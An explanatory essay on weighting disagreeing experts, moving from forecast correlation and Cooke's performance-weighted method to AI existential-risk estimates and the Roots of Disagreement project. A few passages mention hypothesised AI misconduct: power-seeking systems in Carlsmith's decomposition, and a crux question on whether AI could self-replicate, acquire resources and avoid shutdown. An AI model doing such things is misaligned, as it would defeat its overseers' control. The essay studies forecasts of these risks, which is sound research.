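Experts often agree closely. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. In another study, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their forecasts. If the correlation between their errors were the same, the 13 would be worth 1.6 independent forecasters. But Cooke (2025) points out in *Wisdom or Madness* that forecasts can also agree because they are all accurate. He compared 698 experts in 40 panels by where the true answer fell within each expert's stated range of possibilities, and found an average correlation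 of 0.39. If we use this as a rough value for ρ, even an unlimited panel would be worth only about two and a half independent experts.

A less accurate outsider can therefore improve a panel more than another insider would. Suppose four experts from one camp each have an error variance of 1, and their errors are correlated enough that their average forecast has a variance of 0.75. Adding a fifth, equally correlated member of the camp lowers it to 0.73. Adding someone from an independent camp lowers it to 0.56, even if that person's variance is 2 and all five get equal weight.

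### Equal weights, by person or by camp

The simplest rule is to average everyone's answers. It needs no judgment about who is biased, and it worked well for the academics' forecasts in DellaVigna and Pope's study. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* summarises research which found that groups have trouble recognising their best members, so a plain average is often surprisingly reliable.

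The same paper proves that unequal weights beat a plain average if they favour the more accurate people and are no more extreme than the differences in accuracy justify. Take two unbiased experts with independent errors and variances of 0.5 and 1.2. The ideal weights are in the ratio 2.4 to 1, and any smaller ratio that favours the better expert also beats a plain average. Beyond about 10 to 1, the weights do worse than a plain average because they make too little use of the weaker expert's information.

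Averaging forecasts by person gives the most influence to the largest camp, which may be large because of past funding or fashion. The errors from Van den Steen's selection effect cancel only if a panel draws equally on both programs. If each program has a 30% chance of success, but members put their own at 35% and the rival at 25%, a panel with nine members from one program for every one from the other will average 34% for the larger program.

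Giving each camp equal weight, regardless of size, removes this distortion and reduces shared error. With 90 experts from one camp and 10 from another, and the same variances as before, averaging by person gives an error variance of 0.42 and averaging by camp gives 0.28.

The case for weighting by camp is mostly arithmetic, though, and it assumes the camps are equally competent. In 1904, it would have given half the weight to believers in N-rays, which don't exist. Someone also has to decide what counts as a camp, and a school that split in two could double its influence. Many of today's AI researchers would be hard to assign to a camp, because most AI systems combine several approaches.

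### Weights based on test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, began developing a method in the 1980s that weights experts by their performance instead of their membership in a research program. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe it in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Experts answer the questions of interest and perhaps ten test questions from their own field that the organisers can already answer or will be able to answer later. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

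The first score, statistical accuracy, is the probability that someone whose stated chances were correct would do as badly as this expert. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only four of ten answers is far more likely to be overconfident than unlucky, since the chance of so few hits by bad luck is about 1 in 7,000. The second score rewards narrow ranges, because someone who says a cost will be between $1 and $1 billion is accurate but unhelpful. The method multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff.

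*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) examined 49 studies that used the method, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy, though most panels had at least one who did. To test whether the differences between experts were luck, the researchers shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. In 20 of the real panels, average accuracy was higher than in 95% of their shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would have produced about two or three such panels.

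They also set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest. The performance-weighted combination beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. However, its average statistical accuracy was lower (0.43 compared with 0.54), so it won by giving narrower ranges. Some of the method's benefit comes from asking experts for ranges instead of single estimates. Compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates, combining their whole ranges with equal weights reduced prediction errors by 29%, and combining them with performance weights reduced errors by 58%.

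Cooke is himself committed to a research program, since he has spent decades developing the method and helped write its most favourable evaluations. Outsiders have found less support for it. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen tested 14 earlier studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but no significant advantage when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests, which left out one question at a time, are biased against performance weights, and that some of Lin and Cheng's figures don't match their own. The shuffling test is harder to dismiss as partisan, because it doesn't depend on how anyone combines the experts' judgments.

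With few test questions, the weights can be unstable. A study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight had no influence with some groups and all of it with others. The method also takes a lot of work, and Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

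For an expert with a stake in the answer, the choice of test questions matters even more than their number. A symbolic AI researcher could forecast computer hardware very accurately and still underrate neural networks. The agency would need questions on which the two programs compete, such as what results each will get over the next year. Even accuracy on those questions might not show that the expert can forecast the next thirty years, since accuracy on the early questions in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to people's views on long-run risk.

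### Interests, and statements against them

Many people give less weight to anyone who stands to gain. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) supports this with a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors, 38% had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

That gap doesn't show how far money biases a researcher's judgment, because a company may pay mainly for analyses of drugs it expects to look good and may not publish the disappointing ones. Discounting experts' opinions according to their interest in the outcome also loses information, as it would have with the NIH reviewers in Li's study and the physicists who dismissed cold fusion.

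What an interested expert says matters as much as the interest. Suppose a neutral expert says a program will work 80% of the time if it really will and 20% of the time if it won't. One of the program's own members says so 95% of the time if it will work and 60% of the time if it won't. An agency that starts at 50% should update as follows:

| | Chance of success if the expert says it will work | Chance of success if the expert says it won't |
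|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 80% | 20% |
| Member of the program | 61% | 11% |

The member's endorsement of the program is weak evidence because the member would probably have given it anyway. But if the member says the program will fail, the agency should give that more weight than the same statement from a neutral expert. American courts admit some second-hand statements as evidence for a similar reason, since people rarely say things that damage themselves unless they believe them.

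When experts make a forecast that runs against their own interests, it is good evidence that they are sincere, but they can still be mistaken. Schank's warning at the 1984 AI panel was such a forecast, and it turned out to be the most accurate one there. The nuclear industry's high cost estimates also ran against its interests, and they look sensible so far. The wind experts' forecasts ran against their interests too, but were wrong.

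An expert's interests are easy to misjudge. A laboratory director who says the field is far behind may be asking for money. LeCun's criticism of language models while he worked at Meta went against his employer's interests but supported his own research program. If funders are known to reward candour, some applicants will admit small weaknesses to look trustworthy about large ones.

### Goldman's tests for a layperson

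Goldman asks how a layperson who can't judge a subject can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He suggests five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their expertise (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson who cannot check an argument's premises can still watch how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman counts this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first knows more. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth replies, which an expert can learn from a coach.

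Goldman reaches the same conclusion about agreement as Clemen and Winkler, but with a different argument. He imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes. Once a layperson has counted the guru's opinion, a thousand disciples add no evidence. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

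Suppose the first expert believes a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. For a layperson who began at 50%, the expert's belief raises the probability of the claim to 67%. If a second expert goes along with the first 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, their agreement leaves the probability at 67%. If the second expert checks the reasoning, and agrees 90% of the time when the claim is true but only 60% when it is false, their agreement raises the probability to 75%. A second expert's agreement can therefore add evidence even if they are only partly independent of the first. Goldman thinks scientists often have this partial independence because they criticise one another, but he warns that scientists across a whole field may share a bias, or exaggerate their evidence to outsiders when competing for funds.

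Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners certify students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A doctorate from a leading neural network laboratory is good evidence that someone understands neural networks, but weak evidence that the laboratory's assumptions are right.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A layperson can't calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. A record of correct answers is especially convincing when each question had many possible answers, because lucky guesses are then unlikely. Such records are hard to find. A juror can't investigate how an expert witness did in earlier cases, and few scientists have answered as many scored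 questions as the experts in Tetlock's study. Goldman suggests extending trust from proven experts to the people they train, but those students may also inherit the camp's shared errors.

### Motives and reasons

One objection to weighing people's interests is that it ignores their reasons. Minsky competed with Rosenblatt for money and prestige, but that has no bearing on whether a single-layer perceptron can tell if a figure is connected. Anyone who can follow the proof should judge it on its merits. Goldman partly allows for this. His rule about trusting the unbiased expert applies only when the layperson has "no other basis for preferential trust", and someone who can evaluate the arguments has another basis.

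Few laypeople can check an expert's technical argument themselves, however. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for abandoning Goldman's question, but accepts his view that trying to settle a technical dispute for oneself is extremely unpromising, because training gives experts a significant advantage. Experts' forecasts also usually contain some judgment that nobody can check step by step. Minsky and Papert's interests were irrelevant to their proofs about single-layer machines, but were a fair reason for some caution about their guess that deeper machines would fail.

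Interests can also affect which reasons an expert offers. A committed researcher may list five real obstacles facing a rival program and leave out the three that the rival has nearly solved. Checking each argument separately would not reveal the omission. The agency is more likely to find it by showing the list to someone in the rival program and asking what is missing.

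## How to weight experts on AI risk

A government deciding what to do about advanced AI has the funding agency's problem in a harder form. The agency can eventually compare a forecast about neural networks with what the networks achieve. But no one would survive to check a correct forecast of human extinction, and human survival to 2100 would barely help distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 10% chance. The experts also have more kinds of commitment than the symbolic AI researcher did, including careers and company shares whose value may depend on how large the risk is.

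### What each group has at stake

| Group | Main commitments | Expected lean | Why the lean is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI laboratories | Current methods, a salary, often equity | Fast progress, manageable danger | Warnings also advertise how powerful the product is, and some staff joined because they were worried |
| Safety researchers | A view of the danger, and a career that depends on it | High risk | Some may be too optimistic about their own remedies |
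| Academics in rival AI programs | A different method | Slow progress, so little danger soon | They may call current methods unsafe to promote their own |
| Superforecasters | A reputation for accuracy, and a habit of expecting slow change | Low risk | Some belong to communities where worry about AI is common |

People in the same group can have very different stakes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that industry members of its expert panel made forecasts much like the other members', but that the industry's leaders were far more optimistic about progress than the panel. Leaders usually own more of their companies, which gives them a motive for optimism, but they also see unreleased models, which could make them better informed. Their companies' spending is not independent evidence for their forecasts. The firms that invest most are often the ones that expect general AI soonest,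 as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND.

Working in AI safety may make researchers more worried about AI, or people who are already worried may be more likely to enter the field. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) suspect that both happen. They argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that the research community then reinforces this belief. They add that a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the safety community. They also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting, but they do not measure any of these effects.

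A fellowship that trains AI safety researchers could test whether safety work raises people's estimates of the risk. It would ask all applicants for a forecast when they apply and again two years later. Applicants who were barely accepted should start with similar estimates to those who were barely rejected. If the work raises estimates, the accepted group's should be higher than the rejected group's after two years. If they aren't, the field's average could still be too high, because people who overestimated the danger would have been more likely to apply. In that case, it would help to consult people who considered safety work and chose something else.

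### One risk, several questions

Few people know every part of AI risk equally well, so a government can split the risk into questions and ask different people about each.

| Question | Who should know most | Commitment to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| Will current methods reach general AI? | Laboratory staff and academics in rival programs | Each side's loyalty to its own method |
| By when? | Laboratory staff, and forecasters with a record on AI milestones | Companies' need to attract investors |
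| Would it be hard to control? | Safety researchers | Careers that depend on the answer |
| Would society respond in time? | Regulators, historians and superforecasters | Political views about government and industry |

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the risk in a similar way. Hadshar quotes his probabilities for four steps by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act on their own, and an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to do so. He gave a 40% chance that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that do. Finally, he gave a 65% chance that some of those systems will do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is

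0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135,

or about 14%. Further steps brought his estimate of existential catastrophe down to 5%.

A forecast of AI disaster can be split into four steps, whose probabilities are multiplied together. If one camp supplies all four probabilities and each is a quarter too high, the result is almost two and a half times the correct value. Taking the probabilities from different groups makes it less likely that the errors all lean the same way. Splitting the forecast can also make the result too low, because the steps describe only one route to disaster.

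*Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the root disagreements about existential risk. About 40% concerned causal models (what would lead to what) and 26% concerned forecasts. Only 11% concerned values and 4% definitions.

Definitions matter especially when people forecast dates. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. If a government defined "general AI" differently for each camp, it could easily attribute a difference in their forecasts to commitment when the definitions had caused it.

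When both groups assumed general AI by 2070 in follow-up questions after the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters'. Hadshar reports that when the deadline for extinction moved to 2200, the experts' median was 7%, only a little over twice the superforecasters' 3%. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how quickly disaster would follow general AI, and knowing how to build a neural network probably doesn't help much with that question.

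*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts who rated the severity and likelihood only of risks within their own expertise. They could then choose any three of 24 types of risk as their top concerns for the next five years. The category of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. The experts may have been reacting to well-publicised risks outside their own subjects, or considering something the severity scale did not measure.

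### What the weights do to the answer

The tournament's median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. One way to combine such small probabilities is to convert each into log-odds,

ln[p / (1 − p)],

take a weighted average, and convert the result back. The experts' 3% becomes −3.48 and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes −5.57. With equal weights, the average is −4.52, which corresponds to a probability of 1.1%.

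| Weighting | Experts' share of the weight | Pooled chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only | 0% | 0.38% |
| By number of people (29 experts, 88 superforecasters) | 25% | 0.64% |
| Each group equally | 50% | 1.1% |
| Experts count three times as much | 75% | 1.8% |
| Experts only | 100% | 3% |

The highest answer is about eight times the lowest. Anyone who gives each group at least a quarter of the weight gets an answer between 0.6% and 1.8%, a range in which the highest answer is less than three times the lowest.

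Deciding whom to include can matter more than choosing the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a range far wider than the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Hadshar also gives medians for the fifth of each group who best predicted other participants' forecasts, which were 0.24% for experts and 0.088% for superforecasters. Pooling these medians equally gives 0.15%, about a seventh of the result for the full groups. But only five experts were in that top fifth, and being good at predicting other participants' forecasts may have little to do with being right about extinction.

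The result also depends on the type of average. The ordinary average of 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.1%. The ordinary average is correct if one of the two figures is right and each is equally likely to be the right one. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends averaging log-odds, called logarithmic pooling, when experts have interpreted the same evidence differently.

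Some decisions hardly depend on how experts are weighted. Hadshar reports that when participants divided an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI. Even a superforecaster's risk estimate of 0.38% was enough to justify more research. The weighting matters much more for a costly decision, such as whether to stop companies from training more powerful models.

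### Whom to defer to

People who build AI deserve the most weight on what it will soon be able to do. The tournament's experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to the AI progress that then happened. But accuracy on the early questions was unrelated to views on long-run risk, although people who foresee capabilities better may also foresee the danger better if danger grows with capability. A government that defers to technical experts on extinction is also relying on their opinions about international politics and regulation, which their training doesn't cover.

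Superforecasters have a measured track record on many subjects, and few of them have careers that depend on AI being dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust everyone's estimates of extinction risk but would prefer the superforecasters' if they had to choose. However, superforecasters built that record mostly on political and economic questions about the next year or two, and they underestimated recent AI progress by more than the experts did. Their estimate also differs from that of Metaculus, a forecasting website whose combined forecasts have been well calibrated on shorter-term questions. Hadshar lists the Metaculus estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 as 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' figure.

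Giving each camp equal weight makes sense for a government that can't tell which camp's shared error is larger, but the pooled estimate then depends on how the camps are defined. The tournament had no separate group for academics in rival AI programs. If such a group existed and gave a 0.1% chance of extinction, adding it as a third equal camp would cut the pooled estimate from 1.1% to 0.5%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids from physics and the frequency of small ones. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory, so they can only guess. A democratic government can't justify restricting people's freedom with a guess, because it owes them a justification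 that reasonable people could accept.

They add that a forecaster's record can't help with weighting experts, because scores hardly penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably who was better.

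That figure depends on an unfavourable setup, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. Overestimates are much easier to detect when all the questions concern rare events. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events should expect about five to happen. If the true chances are one in a million, almost certainly none will, and there would be less than a 1% chance of that result if the forecasts were right. It is harder to know whether someone who forecasts dam failures well can also forecast extinction from AI.

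The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor came from a reader of their essay, who pointed out that an uncertain risk could be high as well as low. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about the risk they consider unpredictable. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't reduce the risk.

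Their objection also applies less to forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects, which they support because forecasters can build up a record on those questions. A government could therefore weight experts by their accuracy on questions about capability and dates, and accept that nobody has a comparable record on controlling AI.

### Twenty-two people looking for questions that would move them

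A government could ask opposing camps to find out why they disagree, instead of deciding how much weight to give each. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one attempt at this. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts on the subject, recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism movement.

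Participants forecast the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

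The ordinary average of the groups' final medians is 10%, while averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%. When groups are this far apart, the choice of formula can matter more than most choices of weights.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Both could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Their main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely by 2030 but said it would make them more worried, while the concerned group would worry less if there were no such finding by then.

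Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer to this question would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

That is less discouraging than it sounds, because large reductions in the disagreement are hard to achieve. Suppose both sides give an event a 50% chance. A concerned participant who puts the risk at 20% would move to 30% if the event happens and 10% if it doesn't, while a sceptic at 1% would move to 1.5% or 0.5%. The gap would be 28.5 or 9.5 percentage points, which averages 19, the same as now. A question can narrow the expected gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely the event is. In the 2022 tournament, people who disagreed about extinction often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so few such questions may exist. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly notes that if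 a single question could greatly reduce the disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

The two groups agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a broader set of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30% chance over the next thousand years and the concerned group 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Slow work to make institutions more resilient should therefore appeal to both groups, while emergency restrictions make sense mainly to people who expect the danger soon.

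Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did. Technical training in AI can't establish which starting point is better.

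One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would take such a change as a sign of new evidence. But if people update when their peers do, their estimates are not independent.

The project did more to explain the disagreement than a weighted average could. It identified evidence that would matter to each side and recorded forecasts that people can check in 2030. But it did not settle what probability a government should use before then. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the results may not apply to experts with more moderate views.

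### Proposals from 2026

Lohn would still ask experts for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Whatever the two answers leave unassigned counts as ignorance. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of no catastrophe, but a government considers the expert only 30% reliable. Lohn's method multiplies both figures by 0.3, which gives 6% for catastrophe, 24% against and 70% ignorance. This is useful for experts committed to a research program, because a government can discount their warnings without treating its doubt as evidence of safety.

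Asking these extra questions might reveal some agreement between camps that seem opposed. Lohn shows that one group could give a 25% probability of catastrophe and another 0.1% while both put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.05%. They would differ only on the evidence against it and on how much they didn't know. Nobody asked the 22 participants these questions, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

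The method needs a reliability score for each expert, which may be as much of a guess as the original probability. The result also depends heavily on how analysts interpret the answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If analysts assume the experts have no evidence against it, the combined certainty is 32%. If analysts count the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it, the combined certainty is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming.

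Sarma and colleagues distinguish people who expect larger versions of current systems to reach general AI soon, people who think it needs new ideas, and people who expect slow economic change whatever the technology can do. They advise governments to test each policy against all three futures rather than average the groups' forecasts, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasters to be independent of AI companies, although language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of their report.

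A government that prepares for several futures still needs weights, because it has to decide how much of a limited budget to spend on each. Committed experts will also try to influence which futures count as plausible. But Sarma and colleagues suggest a useful safeguard, that governments decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their assumptions. Their examples include AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If experts from each camp state now how much an AI completing such a project would change their estimates, a government can later check whether they changed their minds as much as they said they would.
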